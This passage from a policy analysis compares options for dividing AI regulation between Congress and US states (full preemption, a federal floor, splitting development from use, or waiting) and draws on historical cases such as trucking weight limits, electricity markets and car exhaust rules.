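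| Rule the history favours | Federal, once Congress passes one | State or local, with shared audits |

### Full preemption

Supporters of a broad federal override of state AI laws can cite trucking, where courts seldom struck down low state weight limits and Congress had to override them in 1982. Courts may be no more helpful to AI companies. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly caged pigs, although most of the pork came from other states.

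Congress gave truckers a national rule in place of the state ones, however, and the broadest AI proposals are weak because they offer no such replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress seldom overrides state laws on a technology without putting a federal law in their place. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. The nearest exception to the usual pattern is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which left fares to the market. But by then Congress understood the industry it was deregulating, and the override was narrow.

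Bullock asks what would have happened if Congress had passed a moratorium like the 2025 one when electricity was new. He thinks federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. The example helps his argument because few people now want those decisions made in Washington. But a supporter of preemption could answer that Congress would have repealed the moratorium long before federal officials took on those jobs.

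The electricity studies do not clearly favour either side, because Lyon and Wilson's result is evidence against both state regulation and moving rules to a higher level of government.

### A federal floor

Trahan's November revision would set minimum duties nationally and let states exceed them. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft did the opposite, turning a floor into a ceiling. The best historical argument for letting states exceed federal minimums is that they sometimes acted first and were right. Wisconsin required seat belts in new cars before Congress did, and California's exhaust limits gave federal regulators an example to learn from.

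A federal floor still lets states set different rules, though. After 1974 federal law still let the barrier states hold up heavy trucks, and an AI floor would carry a similar risk if states used that freedom to regulate training.

Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is less clear whether the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months is more protective than the continuous assessment that the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers. Courts could take years to settle each comparison. The rules for car exhaust avoid much of this problem because other states may copy California's standards but may not write a third set. Congress could do the same for AI by letting one state exceed the federal rule and the others choose between the two.

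### Dividing development from use

Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest leaving most uses of AI to the states and starting federal rules with the development of general-purpose models. Congress has made similar divisions before. In 1935 it took over regulating wholesale electricity sales across state lines and left household rates to the states. In 1966 it took over regulating the design of cars and left the regulation of drivers to the states. Both arrangements lasted, and both gave the federal government the part that one state could not handle alone.

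The line between developing AI and using it is less clear than a state border. Idaho's chatbot safety law applies to the companies that operate chatbots. A company might have to change how it trains the model to comply, and Bullock thinks a court could then treat the law as a rule on development. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban effectively set rules for slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated.

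A list of subjects would be easier to apply. Bullock wants Congress to replace the state laws it overrides, subject by subject, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to this by naming three subjects. In 2025, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed that Congress require transparency from frontier developers and, for three years, override state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. His proposal would override state rules on hiring software without putting a federal rule in their place, so by the historical tests it goes further than the FRONTIER Act.

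### State laws until Congress acts

The case for waiting is that states often corrected themselves. They worked out reciprocity for motorists from other states, South Carolina repealed its truck limit within weeks of winning in court, and Colorado rewrote its AI Act before enforcing it. Congress can also move quickly when one state alarms a whole industry. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's rule on labelling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a weaker national one.

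States corrected their own mistakes best when those mistakes hurt people inside the state. South Carolina's growers needed trucks, and Colorado's employers would have had to follow its AI Act. The states that kept low truck limits in the 1970s had less reason to change because much of the traffic was passing through. Most frontier developers are in California, so a legislature elsewhere could impose heavy duties on them with little harm to its own voters, at least until the companies withheld a product there.

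Waiting does not prevent federal intervention, either. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock, who was unsure whether the decision was wise, objected that officials had improvised it under laws written for other purposes and had given the company no due process. State reporting laws do not address these problems, because states have no authority over exports and cannot tell a federal agency what procedure to follow.
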